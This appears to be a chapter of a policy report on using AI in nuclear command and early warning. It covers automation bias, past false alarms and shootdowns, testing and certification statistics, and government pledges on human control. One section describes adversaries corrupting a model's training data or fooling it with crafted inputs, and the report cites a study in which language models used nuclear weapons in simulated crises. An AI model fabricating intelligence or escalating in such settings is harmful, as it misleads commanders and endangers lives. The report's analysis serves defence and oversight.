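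The result is encouraging, but the experiment can't show that military training caused it. West Point selects its students carefully, and the cadets were all American, while the civilians came from nine countries. Only 236 of the 529 cadets contacted completed the survey, for a tiny bonus in their course marks, and those who volunteered may have been more interested in the subject. The civilians also took the survey earlier, when fewer people had used AI tools.

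The experiment may also understate automation bias in practice, because respondents had to commit to an answer before they saw the advice. An officer whose screen already shows "missile, 0.98" has no earlier judgment of their own to compare it with. The design measures how often people change their minds, so it provides little evidence about errors of omission.

The algorithm in these studies gave a simple answer, but a language model can support a wrong answer with a page of fluent reasons. There seem to be no published experiments of this kind on officers advised by a language model, so the nearest evidence comes from medicine. In a 2025 trial, Qazi and colleagues asked 44 doctors in Pakistan to diagnose six written cases with optional advice from ChatGPT. For half of the doctors, the researchers planted errors in the advice on three cases. Those doctors scored 73%, compared with 85% for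 the others. If both groups did equally well on the three cases without planted errors, the doctors given faulty advice scored about 23 percentage points lower on the other three. All 44 doctors had just completed training that covered how to evaluate a language model's output critically.

Warning officers differ from all of these groups. They train repeatedly on one system, know some of its quirks and work in teams with procedures for comparing data, which should make them less biased than students. But they also spend long shifts on events that are almost always harmless. Kahn and colleagues cite a review by Lyell and Coiera (2016), which found that people make more automation-bias errors with an aid that is constantly accurate than with one whose accuracy varies. A very reliable warning system could therefore have the least vigilant reviewers. The experiments are good evidence that warning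 officers will sometimes defer to a wrong machine, but their percentages should not be used in a safety calculation for a warning centre.

### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

The best-known field case involves Patriot, an American air-defence system that can either fire automatically or recommend targets for an operator to approve. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three people. In a third incident, a Patriot radar locked onto an American F-16 and the pilot fired a missile at the radar, but nobody was hurt.

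On 23 March 2003, a US Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait. The battery's software had classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, and the Tornado had not responded to the electronic identification signal. The battery crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire. According to the British Ministry of Defence's 2004 accident summary, the criteria for classifying a track as such a missile were very broad, and the crew's training had focused on recognising generic threats rather than false alarms. The battery's own communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew couldn't see the wider air picture.

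The ministry's investigators thought that if the crew had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. But if the target had been a real anti-radiation missile, waiting could have killed the crew.

On 2 April, another battery shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot. Paul Scharre writes in *Army of None* (2018) that an officer responded to a false missile track by ordering the launchers to "ready", but did not order anyone to fire. The system was in automatic mode, so it fired once a launcher was ready. People were involved throughout, but they didn't realise that the "ready" order amounted to permission to fire.

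A Defense Science Board task force concluded in 2005 that Patriot had operated largely automatically and that the Army had trained operators to trust the software. This approach would have suited a heavy missile attack, but none came. Instead, about 41,000 coalition flights and 60 Patriot units created millions of chances to misidentify a friendly aircraft, so even an error rate of one in a million would produce a few potential shootdowns.

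Automation bias only partly explains why a US Patriot crew shot down a British Tornado in 2003. The crew had little other evidence to weigh against the software, and more sceptical operators would still have lacked a working link to other units. The comparison with nuclear warning has limits, because a missile warning passes through several people and conferences before a president can act on it. The closest parallel is with people at lower levels, such as the bomber crews who started their engines in June 1980 after a faulty chip produced a false warning.

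### What Petrov's doubt does and does not prove

The usual example of good human judgement in debates about AI and nuclear weapons is Stanislav Petrov, who dismissed a false Soviet warning of five American missiles in 1983. *The Algorithm and the Bomb*, by Nazir and Imtiaz, opens with him at his console. *AI In The Line Of Fire*, an article in The Defence Horizon Journal, argues that the false alarms of 1979, 1983 and 1995 show the "irreplaceable role of human judgment", and that they might have ended tragically if AI had been in charge.

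Petrov's decision shows that a person can overrule a machine under enormous pressure. He used knowledge that wasn't built into the warning system, about the likely size of an American first strike. But he later said he had never been sure the warning was false, and that colleagues with a more conventional military background might have reported an attack. If he was right about them, the outcome depended partly on who was on duty that night.

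A bigger problem with the example is that every warning of a nuclear missile attack so far has been false. An officer who disbelieved all such warnings on principle would have been right every time, but would also dismiss a warning of a real attack. We can't tell from history whether a doubting officer had good judgement or was just reluctant to believe the worst. Exercises can help if they include both convincing attacks and convincing false alarms, and instructors score officers on both.

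Human judgement also played a smaller part in some of the other cases than the article suggests. In 1979 and 1980, American officers relied largely on comparing data from different places, which ordinary software can do too. Petrov realised at the time that five missiles would be an oddly small attack. Software could also have flagged this, but only if somebody had thought of it in advance.

### When AI shapes what commanders believe

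Petrov could doubt the satellite warning because he had other information to compare it with. John Shanahan, Project Maven's founder, worries about commanders who would not. In *Lt. Gen Jack Shanahan Remarks on Mitigating the Risks of AI Integration*, a September speech, Shanahan (2026) expressed concern that AI will change the information around commanders, speed up their decisions, shape "what commanders believe to be true" and increasingly act on people's behalf. He argued that these risks may be more consequential than those of giving AI authority over nuclear weapons.

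Public debate pays more attention to AI that launches weapons. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026) discusses the publicity for a King's College London study in which language models used nuclear weapons in 95% of simulated crises. The commentary argues that fears of AI launching weapons draw attention away from more realistic threats.

Shanahan (2025) set out the reasoning in more detail a year before his speech, in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*. He starts from the number of systems that can influence a nuclear decision. The US Air Force alone owns more than 100 NC3 systems, and many other networks, sensors and intelligence tools feed them or could feed them. He considers it "all but certain" that AI will enter these neighbouring systems. An error in one of them could then spread to others, and leaders relying on the result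 might not know that AI had played any part in it, or have time to ask during a crisis.

In the 2026 speech, Shanahan said that the most advanced models increase the familiar risk of automation bias and introduce a more insidious one, which he called "epistemic capture". The term seems to mean losing independent grounds for judgement. A commander with automation bias trusts a wrong output even though better evidence is available. If AI has selected, summarised and interpreted all of the evidence, even a sceptical commander may have nothing to check the output against.

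The problem gets worse if everyone uses the same model. Brittain-Hale and Soldaat (2026), in *AI, Automation Bias, And The Defence Of Clausewitzian Command Judgement*, call this "algorithmic monoculture" and argue that it removes the variety of viewpoints that lets people recognise what a shared model can't. This is a common-mode failure among the reviewers. If five officers in a conference have all read summaries from one model, their judgements are not fully independent, and all five could repeat the same mistake.

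The false report about a Chinese ship in spring 2026 is probably the best public example. According to Hindustan Times' *How AI ‘almost started a war’ between US and China*, an analyst asked a chatbot about intelligence on the ship's cargo from Special Operations Command Pacific in Hawaii. The chatbot combined public information with secret signals intelligence and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to turn the finding into a standard intelligence report. The New Republic's *U.S. Nearly Started Another War After Military Used AI to Write Report* says personnel were preparing to board and aircraft were in the air when officials realised the mistake.

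Biddle (2026), in *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War*, stresses that the error happened under direct human supervision. The analyst made an ordinary error of commission. The report's format, however, gave its readers little reason to treat it differently from any other intelligence report. These accounts all rely on CNN's anonymous sources, and Hindustan Times notes that neither the Pentagon nor the command has issued an official statement.

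Shanahan's argument is hard to test because every intelligence system shapes what leaders believe, with or without AI. He accepts that some of the effects may not differ much from past ones. According to The Decoder, he told the Los Angeles Times after the strike on the school in Minab that a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence. But verification becomes harder if the sources officers would check a report against have also passed through AI.

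Others argue that AI can give leaders a clearer picture. General Cotton argued in 2024 that AI and data tools could improve decisions and speed up data sharing with allies, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration*. He also called for research into cascading risks. Horowitz and colleagues point out that automation has improved safety in airliners and nuclear power plants. Shanahan himself lists better early warning and more consistent tracking of other countries' forces among the possible benefits.

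Slovic and Lin (2026), in *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war*, warn that AI could overwhelm leaders with information and amplify their psychological blind spots. A model that summarises the information would reduce the overload, but it can make the summary clearer by leaving out facts that don't fit, such as a radar that has detected nothing. AI is therefore more likely to help where an officer can quickly check the summary against the original readings, as with a radar track, than where it has merged hundreds of reports into one assessment.

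### Does faster software give leaders more time?

Horowitz and colleagues argue that automation could give leaders more time. Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (2026) instead predicts that AI-enabled warfare will leave less time for human judgement, and that commanders under pressure may receive machine-made menus of options that leave out more creative responses. Military officials from Pakistan, the Netherlands and China gave similar warnings about speed at a summit in Singapore, according to The Next Web's *AI eclipsed nuclear weapons as the dominant threat*.

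How much time AI saves depends on which part of the work it speeds up. Suppose assessing a warning takes three minutes, with 20 seconds for computer processing and 160 seconds for operators to compare sensor readings and talk to one another. Even an infinitely fast computer would save only 20 seconds. To save two minutes, the software would also have to replace 100 seconds of human work, much of which is checking. If leaders then spent 100 seconds repeating those checks, the total saving would fall back to 20 seconds.

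The two minutes would be useful if leaders spent them waiting for radar data. In the earlier worked example, confirmation by an independent radar raised the chance of attack from 21% to about 96%. If the radar detected nothing, the chance would fall to about 0.03%. Either result would help a president far more than two extra minutes to consider the 21% estimate. A more polished presentation of the satellite data wouldn't change the chance of attack, although it might make people feel more certain.

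This would work only if the procedures reserved the extra time for checking. Horowitz and colleagues expect countries that fear losing their ability to retaliate to be the most willing to accept risky automation. Such countries have the strongest reason to use any time saved to launch sooner. If a rival speeds up its own forces in response, both sides could lose the extra minutes. Shanahan concludes that the risks of greatly accelerating nuclear decisions probably outweigh the benefits, which seems right for any tool that saves time by removing a check.

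### Remedies and their evidence

The simplest remedy is to make reviewers record their own judgement before they see the machine's answer. In a 2021 experiment with 199 people, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested this and two similar designs, one of which made people wait for the AI's advice. As a group, the three designs reduced over-reliance compared with showing the advice and an explanation. Participants liked the most effective designs least, so a military that chose its displays by user satisfaction might reject them.

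Reviewers could judge a single missile track before seeing the software's output in little time, but this can't prevent errors of omission, because they never see the events that the software filters out. They would also need to review a random sample of those events. If the software discards 5,000 tracks a month, checking 100 of them would probably reveal an error that affected 5% of the discarded tracks, but would probably miss one that affected only the rarest missiles.

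Displays can also show a confidence score, an explanation and the sources behind an output. Nobody can test a confidence score against real attacks, and explanations can weaken review. Bansal and colleagues found in 2021 that explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's recommendation whether or not it was correct. Sources are more useful because they let the reviewer look at the original radar reading or photograph. Shanahan also wants analysts to disclose any use of generative AI in assessments that support planning for nuclear options. In the Chinese ship case, such a disclosure would have given readers a reason to ask for the original manifest, though it wouldn't have corrected the mistake.

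*AI In The Line Of Fire* recommends training commanders in "AI scepticism" through simulations in which they question the machine's conclusions. It reports no trial of this training, but there is some evidence for training with planted errors. Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008) gave 24 people an aid for diagnosing faults in a simulated process-control system. Those who had seen the aid fail during training checked its advice more carefully afterwards, but the training didn't eliminate over-reliance. In a 2000 study of simulated flight crews, Skitka and colleagues found that training people about automation bias reduced errors of commission but not errors of omission.

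Airports plant fake weapons in X-ray images of luggage to keep screeners alert, but doing the same on a live nuclear warning display would be reckless. A simulated attack on live screens caused the false alarm of November 1979. Frequent tests would also teach officers to assume that any attack they saw was a test. If supervisors planted one attack a week and the chance of a real attack were 1% a year, tests would outnumber real attacks by about 5,000 to one. Planted errors belong on separate training equipment, even though officers may be more alert there than on an ordinary night shift.

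Adding a second reviewer may not reduce errors. In the 2000 study, two-person crews whose members both had the same aid made both kinds of error as often as people working alone. A second reviewer should help much more if they work from the original data without seeing the machine's answer. The next table continues the illustrative example of a reviewer who accepts 60% of outputs unchecked and catches 90% of the errors in the rest.

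| Arrangement | Machine errors that get through |
|---|---|
| One reviewer who sees the machine's answer first | 64% |
| Two such reviewers who accept the same outputs unchecked | 60% |
| One reviewer who judges first, and so accepts only 30% unchecked | 37% |
| One reviewer who sees the answer, and one who never does and catches 80% of errors | 13% |

The last row assumes that the second reviewer's mistakes are independent of the first's, which may be optimistic if both trained on the same exercises. It also assumes that the unaided reviewer can still do the job. Brittain-Hale and Soldaat argue that command intuition develops through practice and that reliance on AI erodes it, so a military that wants unaided reviewers would have to give them regular practice without AI. These reviewers will also sometimes reject a real warning, so their disagreement should lead to another check rather than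 cancel the alert.

A second reviewer also needs the authority to stop an action. In December 2024, the cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down an American fighter jet. Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* reports that a military lawyer on the strike group's staff, outside the ship, noticed friendly "blue tracks" on what others had identified as an enemy cruise missile. A voice on the radio then called, "Stop shooting at us." The Navy's investigation found that the battle watch captain still gave no order to hold fire for almost five minutes. Public accounts of the investigation don't establish that automation bias caused the shootdown, but they show that noticing an error isn't enough to stop it.

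This is the case for a right to delay, which lets a named officer pause an action without first proving that the machine is wrong. Such a rule might have helped the Tornado's crew, since a few more seconds of flight would probably have changed the classification. A right to delay has less experimental evidence behind it than judging first does. As with alarm thresholds, the right rule depends on the action. A two-minute pause before a missile launch could prevent an irreversible mistake, but it could also use up all the time a leader has to decide. Pausing the bombers' engine starts would achieve much less.

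The rule also has to specify what happens if the pause ends before anyone has resolved the doubt. Preparations that crews can reverse could go ahead by default, but a launch should not.

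## Testing an AI function before it is trusted

Reviewers can catch some of an AI system's mistakes, but someone first has to decide whether the system is good enough to use. Evaluators normally decide by running the software many times and counting its failures. In nuclear command, the worst failures are so rare that evaluators will almost always count none, even when the software isn't safe enough.

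A sensible order of work is:

1. State what the function does, who uses its output and what its worst error would be.
2. Fix the highest acceptable rate for that error.
3. Gather test data that the developers haven't used.
4. Run the tests.
5. Run the software beside the old system, without any authority.
6. Approve the software, limit its use or reject it.

Evaluators need to fix the acceptable rate before testing, because afterwards it is tempting to accept whatever rate the software achieved.

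"AI for early warning" is too broad a description to test. The Federation of American Scientists reports that its 2025 workshop placed early warning among the lower-stakes uses of AI, but it also published a memo that places early warning among the higher-stakes ones. The two rankings may be compatible, because the workshop participants had in mind older, rule-based software that merges data streams.

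The same software can also need different tests depending on how it is used. *AI-NC3 Integration in an Adversarial Context* (Wehsener, Reddie and colleagues, 2023) describes a table-top exercise in which officials and AI researchers advised the leader of a fictional country during a crisis. The technical participants were more comfortable with an algorithm that suggested ideas for people to check than with one whose predictions people treated as verified.

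### How little a clean record proves

Suppose software has a probability p of raising a false alarm on any given day. The chance that it runs for n independent days without one is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit on p is the value at which such a clean run would be only 5% likely:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3 / n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. After 300 days without a false alarm, evaluators can be 95% confident that the rate is below 1% a day, or one false alarm every 100 days.

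The earlier example of a warning system assumed one false alarm per 10,000 days. Showing that software does at least that well would take about 30,000 days without a false alarm, or 82 years. If one false alarm occurred, the test would have to last about 47,000 days, or 130 years. Even software with a true false-alarm rate ten times better than required would have about a one in four chance of failing the 82-year test by raising a false alarm.

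The rate of missed attacks is even harder to test, because evaluators would need to see a system detect about 3,000 real attacks in a row to show that it misses fewer than one in 1,000.

The rule is much easier to satisfy for functions that handle many similar cases. If a program found the error in each of 300 target records that analysts knew to be faulty, its miss rate for errors of that kind would be below about 1%. By the same rule, Northrop Grumman's record of no misses on about 83 real events is consistent with a miss rate of 3.5%.

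The trials also have to be independent. A computer can generate 3,000 simulated attacks in an afternoon, but if they are all variations on ten basic plans, they may provide little more evidence than ten trials. Ten successes in ten trials would leave an upper limit of 26% on the failure rate (the 3/n shortcut is too rough for such small numbers).

### Recordings, simulations and exercises

Engineers can replay old sensor data through new software much faster than real time. If the software raised no false alarms on ten years of recordings, that would show that its false-alarm rate is below about one every three years. This is far short of the 10,000-day standard, but engineers could get the result in weeks. The result holds only if the archive kept everything the software needs, people labelled the events correctly, the developers didn't train the software on the same recordings, and future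 conditions resemble past ones.

Simulations can supply the attacks that recordings lack. They can also produce synthetic training data, which comes from a computer instead of a sensor. But using the same simulator for training and testing can hide a model's flaws. If every simulated missile brightens along the same smooth curve, a model can learn to recognise the curve and score perfectly, then miss a real missile whose engine flickers. A separate team should therefore build the test simulator, although both teams could still make the same wrong guess about how an enemy would attack.

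Exercises add people, busy networks and delays. They assume that participants behave as they would in a real crisis, which Falcone doubts. In a 2002 American war game, the general playing the enemy defeated the American side with unconventional tactics. The organisers restarted the game and largely scripted it to ensure an American win. Falcone also cites an analysis of 26 strategic war games in which players used nuclear weapons twice, whereas no president did so in a real Cold War crisis. A model that learned to predict leaders' decisions from these games would probably overestimate how readily leaders use nuclear weapons. This bias matters less for a model that only classifies missile tracks.

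### Running beside the old system

In shadow operation, engineers feed live data to the new software while the old system still does the job. They record the new software's output, but nobody acts on it. Officers on duty shouldn't see it either, since it might change their decisions and spoil the comparison. Analysts later investigate every case where the two systems disagreed.

A year of shadow operation without a false alarm shows only that the false-alarm rate is below about one every four months. If the sensors detected 65 real launches that year and the software caught them all, it could still miss almost 5% of launches over the long run. Shadow operation is more useful for finding ordinary problems, such as a feed that arrives late or software that slows down when data come in bursts.

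Testing would be especially useful to continue during a crisis, because peacetime records contain so little crisis data. For this reason, some participants in an exercise run by Wehsener and colleagues wanted to leave AI systems on in a crisis to test them, but not to rely on them. It might be hard to keep testing separate from reliance, since a frightened official who knows that a second opinion exists will want to see it. Commanders would have to decide in advance who can open the record of the systems' outputs and when.

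Shadow operation also can't show how people behave once they depend on the software. Limited approval is a reasonable next step. For example, a classifier might be allowed to add a note to a doubtful track but not to hide the track.

### When conditions change

Test results apply only to conditions like those in the test. After a distribution shift, for example when an enemy fields a new missile, a function that tested well can perform poorly even though its software hasn't changed.

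Suppose a classifier misses 1% of familiar missiles and 30% of unfamiliar ones. If 2% of the missiles in the test are unfamiliar, its overall miss rate is 1.6%. If 40% of the missiles in an enemy salvo are unfamiliar, the miss rate rises to about 13%. Evaluators should therefore publish a separate result for each type of missile, sensor and region. They can also leave one missile type out of the training data and test the model on it, which gives some idea of how it will handle a missile that nobody has seen.

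Updating a model also resets its clean record to zero, because the new version is a different piece of software. Falcone recommends buying machine learning through agile development, in which engineers release frequent small changes. If they updated a warning model every six months, no version would run live long enough to show a rate below about one false alarm every two months.

Engineers can replay the whole archive of recordings through each new version, which would take much less time than another shadow run. But if developers see the results and adjust the model each time, they will gradually fit it to the archive, so some recordings need to be withheld from them until the final test.

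### Confidence scores and explanations

Mishra and Reiner write that predictive software can help commanders make better-informed decisions by giving them threat assessments with confidence intervals. This is true only if the software is well calibrated, meaning that about 90% of the events it scores at 90% turn out to be real.

To check this, evaluators sort past events into groups by score and compare the average score in each group with the share that were real. A common summary is the expected calibration error:

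ECE = Σ (n / N) × |share that were real − average score|

Calibration error is the average gap between the score given to each group of events and the share that are real, weighted by group size. Suppose a classifier scores 9,000 tracks at 1%, and 1% of them are real. It scores another 1,000 at 90%, but only 70% of those are real. The calibration error is 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02, which is low even though the scores most likely to cause an alert are 20 percentage points too high. Evaluators should therefore check high scores separately. Even then, to confirm that events scored at 99.9% are wrong no more than once in 1,000 times, they would need about 3,000 such events without an error.

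Calibration also depends on the base rate, so a score that was accurate in peacetime could be badly wrong in a war. For example, if real launches became ten times as common relative to false tracks, events the software scored at 50% would be real about 91% of the time.

A model's confidence scores are least reliable on data unlike its training data. Falcone cites an experiment in which an image-recognition network labelled random static as a lion with 99.99% confidence.

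An explanation might show that a model is right for the wrong reasons, perhaps because it has learned to recognise the test range rather than the missile. But Wehsener and colleagues found that AI researchers use "explainable" to refer to technical methods for examining a model, while policymakers often mean that an expert can tell them how the model reached its answer. The expert's account could be clear and convincing but still mistaken.

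Participants in one study suggested a stricter standard, that operators should be able to predict what the software will do even in a situation nobody has met before. Evaluators could test this by asking operators to predict its output in unusual cases. If the operators did little better than chance, the explanations would have taught them little about how the model works.

### Deception and corrupted data

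An adversary can try to corrupt the data a model learns from, or deceive a finished model with misleading inputs. Either attack would undermine the statistics above, which assume that failures happen by chance. A model might fail on only one input in a million, but an adversary who found that input could use it whenever they liked.

Players in the 2023 exercise often asked how they could be sure that nobody had corrupted their systems. They worried most when leaders relied on a single system that merged several data streams. Some suggested reverting to the last trusted dataset, but asked whether that was technically possible. Wehsener and colleagues write that attackers who corrupt data can gain a "liar's dividend", which may leave leaders unable to decide or may cause unintended escalation. They add that if a system lacks credibility, leaders might distrust it when it is right and trust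 it when it is wrong.

More recent work gives little reason to think that engineers have solved the problem. In 2025, Mishra and Reiner listed reliable resistance to deception among the unsolved technical problems. Participants in the Federation of American Scientists workshop that year thought the risk of corrupted data was still high and knowledge of how and when models fail was limited.

Evaluators can reduce the risk by keeping protected copies of the training data, recording where each item came from and appointing a "red team" to look for weaknesses as an enemy would. Red teams are necessary because, as one AI specialist told Wehsener and colleagues, "we will not be able to certify our way to AI Safety". But a red team's failure to find weaknesses doesn't prove that there are none. Evidence that doesn't pass through the model, such as the original radar report, is a more dependable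 protection.

### Invented facts and inconsistent answers

Language models have all of these problems and also invent facts. The Federation of American Scientists calls this "confabulation" and notes that public measurements of it exist, but argues that evaluators still have to test models on the kind of data the models will process in use, which could be highly sensitive. There seem to be no published error rates for language models working with nuclear warning data or classified intelligence.

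The false report about a Chinese ship in 2026 is some of the best evidence available, although it is a single case. Mishra and Reiner write that models make things up less often when they draw on outside documents, but the chatbot in the ship case had outside sources and still got the cargo wrong.

A low error rate for single statements may not be low enough for a whole report. Suppose evaluators check 300 randomly chosen statements from a model's summaries and find none invented. The true rate could still be almost 1%. At that rate, a report with 50 statements would have about a 40% chance of containing at least one invented statement, if the errors were independent.

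Evaluators also need to ask the same question many times and in different words. If each answer has a 95% chance of being right and errors are independent, ten officers who ask separately have about a 60% chance of all getting the right answer. Inconsistent answers are a warning sign, but consistent answers are weak evidence of accuracy, because a model can give the same made-up answer every time.

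### What nuclear certification already requires

The American military has certified nuclear software for decades. Under the Department of the Air Force's *Nuclear Certification Program* (2020), last updated in March 2026, units can use only certified equipment and software in nuclear operations. Design certification covers the item, including its safety and compatibility with the weapon. Operational certification covers the people, who must complete training, pass reliability screening and earn a "Ready" rating in an inspection.

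The Department of the Air Force's *Safety Design Criteria for Nuclear Weapon Systems Software* (2020) contains the detailed software rules. For the most sensitive software, a verification team from outside the developer's company or agency checks the code. The team obtains its own tools and can't tell the developer how it will test. The developer can't hire former members of the team to work on the same software for at least three years. AI evaluators could adopt all these rules with little change. Keeping the tests secret is especially valuable for machine learning, because a developer who knows the test cases can train the model to pass them.

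Other rules would be difficult for a learned model to meet. Verifiers are supposed to examine the source code, which should be intelligible and easy to audit even if another program wrote it. The manual also counts data files and outside parameters as software if they affect how a weapon system operates. A neural network's learned numbers seem to fit that description, but nobody can audit millions of them by reading. A programme that can't meet a requirement must obtain a formal deviation.

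Verifiers finish by rebuilding the program from its source code and comparing it bit for bit with the version the developer delivered. The equivalent for a learned model would be to retrain it on the original data. Small differences in training can produce different weights, so the copies might not match. Even if they did, the same corrupted data could have affected both.

The Department of the Air Force allows lighter retesting after small updates that leave nuclear-critical code unchanged. How much is retested depends on which sections of the software changed. Retraining a neural network can change all its weights at once, so there may be no unchanged section to exempt from retesting.

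Under one existing rule, if a weapon system uses two independent navigation sources based on different physical principles, each source may need less checking, but the software that combines them would most likely need the strictest review, which also looks for sabotage. This rule is a good model for AI that merges sensor data, such as satellite and radar warnings.

The manual does not fully cover the supporting jobs for which militaries want to use AI. It covers software that handles data used to target, arm, launch or monitor a weapon, but its list does not mention missile warning, which presumably has separate rules. It also exempts aircraft mission-planning software because a person enters the targeting data into the weapon system. A wrong target record could therefore pass through an uncertified planning tool, and the certified system would then keep the wrong coordinates intact.

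These rules may already have changed. According to the U.S. Air Force's *DAF Weapons Safety Division Re-writes Nuclear Safety Design Criteria* (2025), staff were rewriting the manual in June 2025 and expected to publish the new version later that year.

### A proposed framework for AI risks

The Federation of American Scientists proposes a standard risk assessment for AI in nuclear command and warhead maintenance. Evaluators would measure how often a model invents facts under realistic conditions. They would also watch operators use it when tired, distracted or under pressure, and simulate attacks on the software and its users.

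Strategic Command, the National Nuclear Security Administration, the Pentagon's research agency DARPA and two Pentagon policy offices would write the framework. Strategic Command and the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office would then apply it. DARPA and the AI office would also join the Nuclear Weapons Council, which coordinates nuclear programmes between the Defense and Energy departments.

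The proposal would fill a gap, since the existing software rules don't require testing whether operators trust a model too much. But it sets no acceptable error rates, so an office could complete every test and still have no basis for rejecting a model. Strategic Command would also help judge tools that it wants to use. The Air Force's rules on independent verification are stronger, and the proposal would be better if it adopted them.

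### Old systems and people should face the same test

Supporters of AI can fairly object that nobody holds existing systems to an 82-year standard. Participants in the 2023 exercise trusted human sources more than machines, but several cautioned that people may overestimate the accuracy of human intelligence. The American warning system also performed poorly in 1979 and early 1980, when there was a threat assessment conference about every 137 days but no attack.

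If evaluators reject an AI system for failing a standard that the system it would replace also fails, they may keep the more dangerous of the two. Comparing them directly is fairer and can be much quicker. Software with the same false-alarm rate as the system of 1979 and 1980 would have only about a 2% chance of running for 18 months without a false alarm. A shadow run of that length with no false alarms would be good evidence of an improvement over that system. The current system is presumably better, so showing an improvement over it would take longer.

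Software that never raised an alarm would pass a test that counted only false alarms, so evaluators also have to compare missed attacks. They could give the same simulated attacks to officers using the old system and officers using the new one. Both groups would face the same flaws in the simulation, which makes the comparison more reliable than either group's score.

An AI function can match the old system's error rate and still carry more risk. Different officers make different mistakes, but copies of one model at every command post could all make the same mistake at once, which is called common-mode failure. Engineers also know many of the old system's faults and have built checks around them. It is therefore reasonable to require new software to do somewhat better than the old system before replacing it, but not to require perfection.

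Whatever the evaluators decide, operators need a fallback for when the software fails or someone switches it off, and they need to practise using the fallback.

| Job | Worst error | Time to correct it | Test data available | Safe fallback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying missile tracks | Hiding a real missile | Minutes | Several real launches a month, but few of unfamiliar missiles | Show operators every track |
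| Judging whether an attack is under way | A false warning that leaders believe, or a missed attack | Minutes | No real attacks, only simulations | Officers compare separate satellite and radar reports |
| Monitoring communications networks | Cutting off a station that needs an order or supplies a warning | Minutes in a crisis | Plenty of normal traffic, few intrusions | Alert a person and keep every link open |
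| Forecasting warhead ageing | Missing a defect that affects a whole type or makes an accident more likely | Usually months or years, but less for a safety defect | Many sound parts, few failures | Full random sampling and laboratory tests |
| Checking target records | Passing a record that places a target on a protected site | Weeks in peacetime, hours or less in a crisis | Records with errors that analysts have confirmed | Hold the target until an analyst has checked the original evidence |
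| Summarising intelligence with a language model | An invented fact that reaches leaders | Minutes to days | Easy to collect, but covers few of the possible questions | Read the original reports |

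## Rules on what may be automated

An AI function could pass every technical test and still do something a government has promised to leave to people. Most public promises concern the decision to use nuclear weapons. Software that sorts missile tracks, forecasts warhead ageing or checks target records runs before that decision, so whether a promise covers it depends on the promise's exact wording.

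### What governments have promised

The American commitment is one of the broadest. In its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the Department of Defense promised to keep a human in the loop for every action "critical to informing and executing decisions by the President" about starting or ending the use of nuclear weapons. "Executing" covers steps after a decision, such as sending the launch order. "Informing" could include missile warning, but the commitment doesn't define which actions are critical. General Cotton used similar words to Congress in March 2025, so the policy seems to have survived the change of president.

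It may be unwise to read too much into the word "informing". In ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI*, an interview with two former officials, Chris McGuire recalls suggesting such a promise at the White House in mid-2021. Pentagon officials found it strange because they couldn't see why anyone would let AI make nuclear decisions. McGuire thinks the sentence got into the review partly because they had bigger things to argue about.

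Britain and France adopted versions of the commitment later in 2022, according to Pranay Vaddi, the other former official. Both countries promise human control and involvement "for all actions critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions". That wording appears in the preamble to the UN General Assembly's *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), a resolution on AI in nuclear command. The preamble also notes the American-Chinese statement of November 2024, but no statement by Russia.

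In the 2024 statement, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed the need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". This is much narrower than the American policy because it leaves out the actions that inform or execute the decision. Both countries could let software detect and assess an attack, draw up the options and recommend one, and still comply with the statement as long as a person made the final choice. Vaddi wouldn't call it an agreement, since the two governments only published the same sentence after a meeting. He still counts it as a success, and McGuire notes that China rarely makes commitments on nuclear policy.

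In October 2026, India's delegate told a UN meeting that AI in nuclear command "raises real questions" and that humans should make any decision to use nuclear weapons, according to News India Times' *India Pushes For "Human-in-the-Loop" AI Controls and Legal No-First-Use Pledges* (2026).

### What Trump and Xi added in 2026

When Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Washington in September 2026, they agreed to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. ("Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's term for AI.) War on the Rocks (2026) quotes a statement from the Chinese account that "AI must be kept under human control", but no equivalent from the American one. None of the quoted passages mentions nuclear weapons, and the arrangements include no enforcement or verification. The meeting therefore appears to have set no new limit on AI in nuclear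 command.

The White House said its AI dialogue with China would meet by November, Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in early November that the United States had established the dialogue and expected to exchange best practices for testing advanced models and for keeping human judgement in command, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik. Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary* reported that the two sides would advance the dialogue in Shenzhen, where Trump and Xi met on 19 November. The leaders discussed AI there, but there seems to be no public report of a separate session between officials, so whether the dialogue met on time depends on whether the leaders' discussion counts as a meeting.

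The Shenzhen talks may have produced a broader commitment than the September meeting, covering conventional war as well as nuclear weapons. According to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, Bessent told CNBC the day after the talks that both leaders had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes", and that AI should not be autonomous "for major military actions". But VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that the agreement did not appear in any written statement after the talks. The White House didn't respond when The Epoch Times asked for more detail (Frudd, 2026, *Bessent*).

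The wording is also weaker than the 2024 version in one respect, because a person can be "involved" in a decision without controlling it, as when an officer presses a button to accept a machine's recommendation. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that without clearly defined limits, commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on such recommendations.

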